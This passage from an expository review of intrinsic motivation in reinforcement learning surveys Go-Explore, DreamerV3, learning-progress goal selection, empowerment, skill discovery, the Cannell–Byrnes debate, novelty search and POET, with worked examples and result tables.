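Go-Explore uses the second remedy for the passage with 20 forks, saving positions. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that agents with bonuses explore badly for two reasons. They forget how to reach promising places, and the random actions they take on the way back often keep them from getting there. Go-Explore keeps an archive of positions and repeats four steps:

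1. It picks a position from the archive, favouring ones that have come up less often.
2. It restores the game to that position.
3. It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the agent keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new kind of position to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better route there.

To decide what counts as new, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens that then look the same as one "cell". A second stage trains a policy on the best sequences of actions so it can handle random variation in the game.

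| Average score | PPO | PPO with RND | Go-Explore | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The scores are not a controlled comparison, because Go-Explore used two billion frames to find the sequences and usually ten billion more to train the policy, while most of the RND experiments used about two billion in total. Ecoffet and colleagues also ran a closer comparison with a simulated robot arm, which earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore found none in two billion, because it earned bonuses for touching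 the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves within 20 million frames.

Go-Explore's first stage includes no curiosity reward, so it is a counterexample to the claim that training on hard exploration problems must include one. It still favors unfamiliar cells, but through the program that chooses where each attempt starts rather than through the learner's reward. In these experiments, that program weighted each cell by 1/√(C + 1), where C is how many times the cell had come up. This is almost the same formula as the count bonus.

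Go-Explore also depends on restoring a saved game, which is impossible for a robot in a real kitchen. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore built a version that trains a policy to travel back to the chosen cell. With cells based on the agent's location and keys instead of coarse images, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. But it rewards the agent for each cell it reaches along the way, which reintroduces a reward other than the game's score.

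### Milestones on the way to a diamond

The remaining remedy is to reward each correct step. Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and Lillicrap (2025) took roughly this approach in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Their program, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. To get a diamond, a player must gather materials and make a series of tools. The agent earned one point for each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond itself, the first time it obtained that item in an episode.

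DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model, but it gets no reward for surprise, novelty or improving the model. Its training objective includes a small entropy term, which favours varied actions to keep the agent from settling on one habit too early. This term isn't curiosity, because it encourages random behaviour whether or not the agent has anything left to learn. DreamerV3 is good evidence that learning a long chain of skills does not require a curiosity reward. It is weaker evidence about sparse rewards, because someone who already knew how to get a diamond chose which intermediate steps to reward.

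### Comparisons from 2026

Work on bonuses has continued, and *Count Counts* (2025) applies them to language-model training. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) helps explain the mixed results on Atari. It pairs six network architectures with episodic bonuses, which reward novelty within the current attempt. In one memory task, the bonuses helped agents that were stuck but did almost nothing for those already succeeding. In another, they had no effect. In a third, agents lost points each time they fell off a path. Agents without a bonus learned to stay in the safe area and never found the reward, while those with a bonus fell more often but solved the task.

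*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a newer type of bonus with RND and other methods on four small classic problems and six Atari games. This selection is too narrow to show whether newer bonuses would do better than older ones across 60 games.

Curiosity rewards help most when a learner would otherwise find no reward or stop looking for one. In those cases, they can let it succeed at a task it would otherwise fail. When a learner already finds rewards, adding a curiosity bonus often makes little difference and sometimes does harm. Go-Explore and DreamerV3 show that even very hard tasks can be solved in other ways, although both rely on help that may not be available outside a simulator.

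### Hard games and open-ended ones

All these tasks were hard, but each would eventually run out of new things to learn. With cells based on location, Go-Explore found all 255 rooms in Pitfall. With similar help, its agents mastered the third level of Montezuma's Revenge, and the levels after that are nearly identical. One agent scored more than 40 million points in the equivalent of 58 hours of play. It could keep raising its score without learning anything new, much like the agent that counts to ever higher numbers.

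The curious agents also stayed active without necessarily learning more. Once an agent with RND had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it would often jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments still earned a bonus because they were rare in the agent's experience. In two-player Pong, they trained a single curious network to control both paddles, and the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator. The rallies could lengthen as the agent improved, but the game itself did not change.

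A run of this kind might count as open-ended for a limited period, as Hughes and colleagues allow, while the agent was still finding new rooms or levels. Even then, curiosity would not deserve all the credit. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity does well in video games because designers arrange them to lead a player from one new thing to the next. If so, the designers had already chosen much of what the agent should learn next, and the agent ran out of new material when it reached the end of what they had built.

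## Agents that choose their own goals

An agent can predict the world well without being able to do much in it. Someone who has watched a thousand tennis matches may know where a serve will land and still fail to return it. A world model predicts the result of an action, but to have a skill, the agent must also be able to find an action that produces the result it wants. In principle, it could search for that action by imagining different ones until the model predicts that result. But if a robot arm's movement takes 32 numbers to describe, and each number has only ten possible values, there are 10³² possible movements, and most of them may never touch the object the robot is trying to move.

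Some researchers therefore reward progress at goals instead of progress in prediction. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) calls this competence-based intrinsic motivation and contrasts it with the knowledge-based kind, such as curiosity. An agent could have a competence-based drive without being curious. For example, it might care how well it throws a ball but not why balls fall. If the agent also generates its own goals, it is called autotelic.

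### How an agent decides what to practise

The algorithm is a loop with five steps:

1. The agent generates a goal, such as "push the ball to the left edge of the table".
2. It attempts the goal, usually by slightly varying the best movement it knows.
3. It records what happened and how close it came.
4. It compares its recent success at this goal, or at similar ones, with its earlier success. The difference is its estimate of learning progress.
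5. It chooses the next goal, favouring those with the most progress but sometimes picking one at random.

Suppose the agent has three goals and has tried each of them many times.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent practises B. If it had chosen the goal with the highest success rate, it would have repeated A, which it has already mastered, and if it had chosen the hardest goal, it would have kept failing at C, which may be impossible. Once success at B levels off, progress falls to zero as well, and the agent has to choose another goal. By then, what it learned from B may have made C achievable. But an impossible goal and one that is still slightly too hard both show zero progress, so the agent can only find out whether C is achievable by trying it again,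 which is why it needs the random choices in step 5.

Estimating progress takes many attempts. If each success rate for B comes from 20 attempts, the difference between them will typically be off by about 0.15 by chance, so a measured improvement of 0.20 might not be real. With 200 attempts for each rate, the typical error falls to about 0.05, but the agent then needs 400 attempts for a single goal. Most systems reduce this number by pooling similar goals.

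These agents also learn from failures. A robot that tries to push a ball to the right but pushes it to the left has learned a way to push it to the left. Because the agent calculates its own scores, it can rescore all its stored attempts against any goal it chooses later.

### Robots that follow learning progress

The early robots in this line of work had no explicit goals. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) rewarded progress in prediction, as Schmidhuber had, but they wanted a method that would work on a physical robot with several possible activities. In such a robot, switching activities can easily look like learning. If the robot stops trying to grip a toy, which it predicts badly, and looks at a wall, which it predicts well, its average error drops even though it has learned nothing.

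They solved this by dividing the robot's experience into regions and measuring progress separately in each. The program starts with one region. When a region contains too many examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors. The robot usually picks the action whose region has shown the greatest recent drop in error.

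They first tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds and had to predict its distance from a toy. At some pitches the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. At others the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove. At the remaining pitches the toy moved at random. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, then on those that made it stand still, and largely avoided those that made it move at random. Over 100 runs, it finished learning to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead early in a run because a third of its actions made the toy stand still anyway.

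In the better-known experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or hit. Five numbers controlled how it turned its head, swung a leg and crouched to bite. Its sensors detected only whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. In one typical run, the robot first moved at random, then mostly looked around, then bit and hit out in all directions. Later it bit mainly at the toy it could bite, and finally it hit the toy that would swing.

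Each run with the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from recordings of it and ran that 200 times. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included one of frequent successful hitting. In 34% of runs, the robot went through the full sequence, from looking around to misdirected bites and blows and then to well-aimed ones. Nobody had rewarded biting or hitting, so the results are fair evidence that a drive to predict can produce skills as a by-product. But the designers had supplied ready-made bites and blows, and everything on the mat returned to its starting position after each action. With so few movements, learning what they all do is more or less the same as learning how to use them.

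Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, gave a humanoid robot explicit goals and a harder problem. The robot could reach two joysticks with one arm, and 32 numbers described each movement. One joystick steered a second robot, which could hit a ball that switched on lights and sounds. The other joystick had no effect on anything else. The designers defined a space of goals for each of 15 objects, including the robot's own hand. Each goal was a path for the object to follow. The robot could not affect eight of the objects, including two that wandered at random like a cat and a dog.

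The robot made 5,000 attempts under each of five rules:

- Random movements produced a wide variety of hand positions but affected little else.
- Goals for the ball alone did no better than random movements, and sometimes worse, because the robot kept aiming at the ball before it could work the joysticks.
- A fixed curriculum, from the hand to the sounds, gave mixed results. In some trials the robot failed to discover the next object before its time on the current stage ran out.
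- Random goals from all 15 spaces worked much better, and the robot discovered the lights and sounds.
- Choosing the goal space by learning progress worked about as well as choosing it at random.

The results under random goals show that variety helped because learning to handle one object made the robot more likely to discover the next. Random movements and attempts at hand goals almost never moved the useful joystick, but about 5% of attempts to move the other joystick did. About 15% of attempts to move the useful joystick, in turn, moved the second robot.

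Choosing goals by learning progress led the robot from easy objects to hard ones in an orderly sequence, but had no clear advantage over choosing at random, even though more than half of the random goals were for objects the robot could not move. Three trials of each rule may be too few to detect a modest difference. Still, the experiment is better evidence for having many goals and reusing failed attempts than for using a drive to choose among goals. In a later journal version with the same title, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) describe the approach as autotelic learning.

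Learning progress should matter more when impossible goals outnumber possible ones, or when the agent forgets. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *CURIOUS*, which trains a single neural network on several kinds of goal for a simulated arm, such as reaching, pushing and stacking. CURIOUS favours goals where success is changing most, whether it is rising or falling. If success at one goal fell from 0.95 to 0.70, CURIOUS would practise that goal again, whereas an agent that sought only improvement would ignore it. Colas and colleagues report that this makes the agent more robust to distracting goals, forgetting and changes in its body.

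### Who supplies the goals

The robots chose their own goals, but only within limits set by their designers. Forestier and colleagues' robot could invent a path for the ball that no one had thought of, but it could not set goals about anything other than the paths of those 15 objects. The designers of CURIOUS likewise fixed the kinds of goal in advance. One way to loosen this restriction is to learn the goal space from data. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) describes an agent that learns its goal space by observing another agent, so its goals still depend on what the other agent has done.

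In Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2013), a program searches for a new task paired with a change to its own problem solver. It first tries pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. It accepts a pair if the old solver fails at the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything the program learned before. The program then adds the task to its repertoire and starts again. Sigaud and colleagues note that researchers who generate training tasks automatically often cite this work.

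| System | What it favours | What the designers supplied | New kinds of goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on the play mat | Progress in prediction | Movements and sensors, but no explicit goals | No |
| Robot with joysticks | Progress at goals | A goal space for each object | No |
| CURIOUS | Any change in success at goals | Several kinds of goal | No |
| PowerPlay | A task that has just become solvable | A language for describing tasks and a way to check solutions | Possible in theory |

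In theory, PowerPlay can invent any task that a program can describe and check, so new kinds of task could appear. Its rule also rules out one version of the agent that counts to ever higher numbers. Once the solver has learned to add one to any number, counting to the next number is no longer a task it fails at, so the program has to look for something else. But a solver that memorises each answer separately could continue with such tasks indefinitely, because a task has to be new under the rule but doesn't have to be worth learning. The first experiments used small neural networks and simple problems, so they leave open whether the search would reach interesting tasks in a reasonable time.

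### Evidence from children and adults

The robots on the mat were meant to resemble infants, so it matters whether infants follow learning progress. Kidd and colleagues (2012) showed infants sequences of events and found that they preferred those of intermediate complexity. A learner that seeks progress would behave this way, but so would one with a simple preference for moderate novelty. Poli and colleagues (2020) came closer to separating the two by calculating how much each event would teach an ideal learner. Eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when there was little left to learn. This supports a link between learning and attention in infants, but looking at a screen is very different from choosing a skill to practise.

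*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten et al., 2021) gave adults a choice closer to the one between goals A, B and C. They could move freely among four guessing games, one of which had no pattern to learn. Their success rates influenced their choices, mainly by steering them away from games that were too easy, but the statistical models that best fitted the choices also included learning progress. This is the most direct evidence that people track their own progress, though it comes from a short experiment with simple games.

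In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed how 26 children and 24 adults played in a much richer setting. They used Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers also trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic rewards, one for reaching the edge of familiar territory and one for visiting varied states. They rewarded a third kind for staying healthy and for achievements in the game.

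Adults explored better than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on every measure. Agents given the game's own rewards beat the intrinsically rewarded ones on most measures and did about as well as adults in achievements per attempt, though partly because the researchers used the same achievements for the reward and for scoring. The agents also needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. However, most of the people had played video games before, and 77% of the children had played Minecraft itself, so people's advantage may come more from what they already knew than from a better kind of motivation.

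Players who did well had visited more varied states and had more empowerment, which measures how much their actions could influence what happened next. Information gain was not related to success in this way, perhaps because the researchers estimated it from how often players had tried each action in each state, so pointless actions also raised it. We can't infer what the players wanted from these correlations, because someone who has made a pickaxe can reach more states and affect more of the world, whatever their reason for making it. Lidayan and colleagues did not measure learning progress, but they mention that many more children than adults stopped early, including some who were advancing very quickly. This would be surprising if children simply followed learning progress, although children in a museum may have stopped because they wanted to do something else.

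The children's words fit the idea of autotelic learning somewhat better. Some talked to themselves as they played, and those who more often stated goals, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). This analysis included only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call it preliminary. Talking about goals may help children reach them, but children who are good at the game may also have more definite goals to talk about.

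### From children to every learner

Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) conclude that robots "should certainly be equipped" with intrinsic motivation if they are to develop in an open-ended way. Besides the comparison with children, they argue that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually perform thousands of tasks, and engineers cannot be expected to write a reward and a series of easier versions for each. Engineers also often misjudge what will be easy for a robot. The mixed results of Forestier and colleagues' fixed curriculum lend this some support.

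This is a good argument against designing every lesson by hand, but it does not show that the learner needs a drive. A teacher or a program that recorded success at goals A, B and C would also assign B. Even Oudeyer and colleagues, in their 2016 review, allow that a learner might get information about its progress from toys, games or other people instead of measuring it internally. In Forestier and colleagues' robot, the progress score affects only the choice of goal space, and a separate part of the system selects movements to reach the current goal. If the same goal selector ran on another computer and sent the robot its goals, the robot would learn the same things, but it would be harder to say that it had a drive of its own.

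Another weakness of the comparison with children is that, even if they rely on learning progress, they may do so because of circumstances that a machine need not share. No parent can track a child's success rates from minute to minute, whereas a training program can record every attempt. Children also don't learn through their drives alone, since adults choose many of their toys, talk to them and show them what to do. Oudeyer and colleagues call this "just a help", but no one has tested how far curiosity would take children without it.

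The comparison is most convincing for a robot that works alone in unfamiliar surroundings, with no one to judge which goals it can learn. Choosing at random was good enough when seven of 15 goal spaces were useful, but if only seven of 15,000 were useful, 5,000 random choices would hit a useful one about twice. A robot that tracked its progress would still depend on luck for its first success, but it could then stay with that goal space as long as it kept improving.

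## Empowerment as a reward for control over the future

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. It can continue to reward an agent in a fixed world, where curiosity fades as the agent learns how that world works. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment and knows a city perfectly would still prefer the central station to a locked cellar, because it has more choices at the station.

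In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a guide for agents with no particular task. They noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, people pursue money, and Othello players try to keep many moves available. In each case, the agent gains options useful for many purposes.

### How to calculate it

Klyubin and colleagues treat the connection between actions and later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent puts in a sequence of actions a, and the observation o that follows the last action comes out. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that this channel can carry:

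E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(o | a) · log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)],

where the sum runs over all action sequences and all observations.

- p(o | a) is the probability of observing o after the actions a. It depends on the agent's body, its sensors and its surroundings.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing a. It is hypothetical, and the agent need not actually behave this way.
- p(o) is the probability of o for someone who doesn't know which actions the agent chose. It equals Σ p(a) · p(o | a), summed over all a.
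- The logarithm measures how much knowing the actions helps to predict o. Its average, which is the whole sum, is the mutual information between actions and observation.
- The maximum means trying every possible p(a) and keeping the highest result. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do, whatever it goes on to do.

Suppose an agent on a grid observes its position and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In the open, these five actions lead to five different cells. If the agent chooses each action with probability 1/5, then p(o) is 1/5 for each cell, and p(o | a) is 1 for the cell the action leads to. The empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

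In a corner, walls block two of the moves. Those two moves and staying put all leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes. Choosing the five moves equally often would give 1.37 bits, because the agent would stay in the corner three times out of five. The best p(a) gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If walls surround the agent, every move has the same result and its empowerment is 0.

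Empowerment is also 0 if the floor is so slippery that every move sends the agent to one of the five cells at random. The agent has no control, because knowing its move doesn't help to predict where it will land. But an agent that sought surprise would earn 2.32 bits at every step on this floor, just as it would keep earning reward from a noisy television.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In five steps on an open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. A fixed box lowered a nearby agent's empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells, by blocking its way. A box the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of positions for the agent and the box. If the agent couldn't perceive the box, being able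 to push it did not increase empowerment.

### Control with nothing left to learn

An agent can control things that it does not understand, just as it can predict events that it cannot influence. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) point out in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that many reinforcement learning agents control their environment well without a model that predicts what they will observe. They warn that trying to understand everything could distract an agent from gaining control.

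Another difference is that a curiosity reward depends on what the agent has already experienced, while empowerment depends on the agent's current situation and what it could do from there (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*). Empowerment can therefore give an agent a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn.

They tested this in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. At each step, for every action the agent could take, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations they led to. The agent then took the action with the highest count. The program used a random sample because, with 12 possible actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length.

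The same rule produced different structures depending on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases with the blocks. A flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, since it could not have got out of a hole. In another experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and walked across. It also avoided touching the lava, although there was no penalty for dying, because a dead agent has no influence over anything.

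Nobody had rewarded the agents for building stairs or bridges, so these results show that empowerment can produce useful behaviour without a task. They are much weaker evidence about learning, because Salge and colleagues gave the agents an exact model of the world. In a typical run, the climbing agent's empowerment rose for about 700 turns, and then the agent mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. It was still receiving reward there, but the reward no longer led to anything new. An empowerment drive keeps an agent learning only while new knowledge or skills would give it more control.

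Salge and colleagues note that an agent that has to learn its own world model may also mistake an unfamiliar place for a random one and avoid it, even though exploring the place would show that it offers a lot of control.

There may also be a more general conflict between control and learning. Plasticity, the mirror image of empowerment, measures how much an agent's observations can influence its later actions. David Abel has proved that no agent can maximise both, according to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026). An agent can still have a good deal of each, but one with maximum control would have to give up some of its capacity to respond to what it observes.

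### Learning skills without a task

Salge and colleagues' agents used empowerment to choose where to be and what to build. Gregor and colleagues used the same mathematics to teach an agent skills. Their method, variational intrinsic control, trains two networks together:

1. The program picks a skill z, which at first is only a label, such as "number 7".
2. The agent acts according to a policy that takes this label as an input.
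3. When the agent stops, a second network guesses the label from where the agent started and where it ended up.
4. The agent earns r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct label, s stands for the start and end states, and p is the probability with which the program picked it.
5. Training improves both the policy and the guesses.

With eight equally likely skills, if a network gives the correct label a probability of ½, the agent's reward is −1 + 3 = 2 bits. The reward is highest when each skill leads to a different place, so each label gradually comes to stand for a particular destination. In a simple grid world with 30 labels, the agent learned to go to a different area for each one.

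These skills let the agent react to what happens on the way. In earlier calculations of empowerment, the agent chose all its actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid of four rooms where the agent was pushed in random directions. Agents that committed to 25 actions in advance could reliably reach the equivalent of about 5 different places, while agents that observed their position at each step could reach about 46. Calculating empowerment from actions chosen in advance can therefore badly underestimate an agent's control.

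The method worked less well with neural networks than with simpler models. It also had trouble with exploration, and Gregor and colleagues write that their algorithm "seems to fail to push into new state regions". When the agent reaches a new place, the second network hasn't yet learned which skill leads there, so it probably guesses wrong and the agent earns a low reward. A curiosity reward would usually be high there.

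Their second algorithm replaced the labels with the actions themselves, which the guessing network had to infer from the final observation. This made training easier. In a small world with three movable blocks, the agent first learned to go to different places, then to push the blocks around, and eventually it could produce roughly 1,200 different arrangements. In another test, its actions changed which two digits appeared on a screen, while chance determined the handwriting. The agent learned to control nearly all of the 100 possible pairs and wasn't distracted by the handwriting. However, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that the second algorithm's reward is biased, which keeps the agent from reaching the highest possible empowerment.

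Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made skill discovery work with more complicated simulated bodies. Their method, DIAYN, guesses the skill from every state the agent visits, and adds a reward for varied actions so that the skills spread out. It also picks all the skills equally often, whereas variational intrinsic control learned which skills to pick and soon practised only a handful. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) objects that fixing the probability of each skill abandons part of the original purpose, but agrees that variational intrinsic control had a noisy reward and unstable training.

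Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller to choose among these skills. The controller got the cheetah over hurdles and the ant to five points in order. It did better on both tasks than standard algorithms and an agent with a curiosity bonus. Starting from the best available skill also sped up learning on ordinary tasks, although this comparison did not count the time spent learning the skills.

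### What the skills guarantee

A high DIAYN reward guarantees that an observer can tell the skills apart, but not that the skills are useful. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical result about two skills on a square grid. Leaving aside the reward for varied actions, the skills get the highest possible score if one wanders evenly around the top half and the other around the bottom half, which lets an observer always identify the skill. But if a later task is to stand on one particular cell of a 10 × 10 grid, the better skill spends only 2% of its time there, compared with 1% for an agent that wanders over the whole grid. Having a separate skill for staying on each cell would take 100 labels.

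The skills can therefore be a good starting point for later tasks, but nothing guarantees that one of them will solve a given task, or even come close. DIAYN's skills could imitate a cheetah standing upright, flipping or falling on its face, but not one doing a handstand. Results on the ant's task improved when the experimenters gave the second network only the position of the ant's body, which hints at what the task requires.

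The number of labels also limits how long this kind of learning can continue. With K equally likely skills, the average reward cannot exceed log₂ K bits, or about 4.9 bits for 30 skills. Once the second network can identify every skill with certainty, the agent gets no additional reward for learning another. A designer can add labels, but then the designer, rather than the drive, determines when the agent should learn more.

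### Does a complex world require such a drive?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, wrote in an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that learning at a human level in complex environments requires curiosity or empowerment. He says he is unsure which of the two better describes human learning.

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* sets out his argument more fully, starting with evolution. A human infant's brain couldn't plan directly for reproduction because it is too far in the future. But having more options helps with nearly every long-term goal, so a drive for empowerment would give the infant a useful signal straight away. In the exchange with Byrnes, Cannell added that drives such as hunger and thirst subside too quickly to train a brain, and that the real world, unlike an Atari game, doesn't supply a score. He concluded that curiosity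 and empowerment are the only workable solutions to the problem of rare rewards.

Byrnes agrees that a powerful learning machine would have some kind of curiosity drive, at least early in training, but he sees no need for a separate empowerment drive. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he objects that infants cannot realistically calculate which actions will empower them. He thinks evolution gave humans simpler drives that approximate empowerment, such as a fear of heights, and that people learn from experience that money is useful. Cannell replies that infants start out unable to control even their own limbs, and that a general mechanism for learning control explains how they learn to control their limbs and later to influence other people.

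The two also disagree about whether curiosity needs direction. Byrnes worries that a curious machine might spend forever studying complicated patterns it generates in its own head, so he would add a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids this problem, but he acknowledges that Klyubin and colleagues' version has its own loopholes. A program that can make a computer repeat whatever it types has almost complete control over what it observes, and so does a robot in front of a mirror. Cannell would close these loopholes by measuring influence over the state of the world instead of over observations, but the agent would then need a good model of the world before it could calculate its reward.

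Taken literally, Cannell's claim conflicts with the success of Go-Explore's first stage and of DreamerV3, neither of which used a reward for curiosity or empowerment. He could fairly reply that Go-Explore relied on saved positions and DreamerV3 on milestones that people had chosen. His claim would then be more plausible but much narrower, since it would apply only to learners that have neither.

The experiments on empowerment do not fill this gap. Cannell himself notes that most of them took place in simple worlds, often with a known model. He argues that an agent seeking empowerment would first become curious, because it must understand the world to control it. This might be true of an agent that can foresee the benefits of learning, but in Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm, the reward for control discouraged the agent from entering unfamiliar places.

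Cannell's premise that control helps with nearly every long-term goal also weakens his conclusion. If the premise is true, an agent that plans well enough would seek control to achieve whatever goal it already has, without a separate drive. The premise supports building in a drive for control mainly for agents that cannot yet work out that control is useful.

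## Novelty search and evolution without a drive in the learner

Cannell argues from evolution that infants need a drive, but evolution can also be evidence for the other side, because it has kept producing new kinds of organism without a drive. Evolutionary algorithms imitate evolution in software. They keep a population of candidates, such as small neural networks that steer a robot, score each one, and make slightly altered copies of the best. The score usually measures success at a task, but novelty search scores candidates on how differently they behave from earlier ones.

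### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced the method, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes it more fully. The designer first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where it ended up. The program compares this behaviour, x, with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these:

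ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold joins the archive.

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but k = 3 makes a simpler example. Suppose one robot ends up 20 units from the exit, in a dead end where earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its novelty is 2. Another robot ends up 200 units from the exit, and its nearest neighbours are 30, 40 and 50 units away, so its novelty is 40. Novelty search favours the second robot, whereas selection by closeness to the exit would favour the first.

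They compared the two rules and random selection in two mazes. Each rule had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 attempts per run.

| Successful runs out of 40 | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Random selection | 21 | 4 |

Even in the medium maze, selection by closeness needed about three times as many attempts as novelty search. Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the exit but stop short of it, and in the hard maze the right route goes a long way in the wrong direction first. A robot that got partway along this route finished farther from the exit than one in a dead end, so selection by closeness tended to eliminate it. Under novelty search, robots scored poorly for stopping in a dead end once several others had stopped there, and a robot that got a little way along the right route scored well for reaching somewhere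 new.

The result has held up in at least one harder test. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while selection by closeness succeeded in none.

### Where the pressure for novelty acts

The robots themselves do not seek novelty. Each robot's network receives the distances to nearby walls and the direction of the exit, and its output turns the robot and moves it forward. The network has no access to the archive, and the program calculates the novelty score only after the attempt ends. Successful robots typically went straight through the maze to the exit, and they would presumably do the same on later runs, when the exit was no longer new.

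Lehman and Stanley compare novelty search to research on curiosity, but note that it operates on an evolutionary timescale. It resembles a count bonus, except that a count bonus trains a single policy, whereas novelty search applies the pressure for novelty to a population by selecting which networks reproduce.

One could reply that the real learner is the whole program, including the population and the archive, and that this learner does have a drive. Novelty search would then support the claim that open-ended learning needs a drive, although the drive would not have to belong to anything that acts in the world. If the learner is the individual robot, novelty search is a counterexample to the claim that exploring requires curiosity as a final goal. In both cases, something in the system selects for novelty, so novelty search does not refute the weaker claim that open-ended learning requires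 such selection.

### Many niches instead of one goal

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. If it compares robots only by where they end up, one that staggers to the exit scores the same as one that gets there efficiently. Quality-diversity methods add pressure to improve. The best known is MAP-Elites, by Mouret and Clune, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. For a walking robot, each cell might cover a range of stride lengths, and the program would keep the fastest walker in each. A slow walker with an unusual stride survives because it competes only with others in its cell.

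A candidate from one cell can also produce offspring that win a place in another, which researchers call goal switching. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier program that evolved pictures until an image classifier recognised them as various kinds of object. A successful picture's ancestors had often been the best examples of an apparently unrelated kind of object. Wang and colleagues also class Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of positions, as a variation on these methods.

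Quality-diversity methods do not invent new problems, however. Once the program has filled the cells with good candidates, it has little left to do.

### POET and the invention of problems

POET tries to remove this limit by generating problems along with their solutions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course had its own agent, a neural network that controlled a two-legged walker. POET started with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeated three operations:

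1. It created new courses by randomly altering ones whose walkers were already doing well. It rejected courses that were too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gave priority to those least like earlier ones.
2. It trained each walker on its own course.
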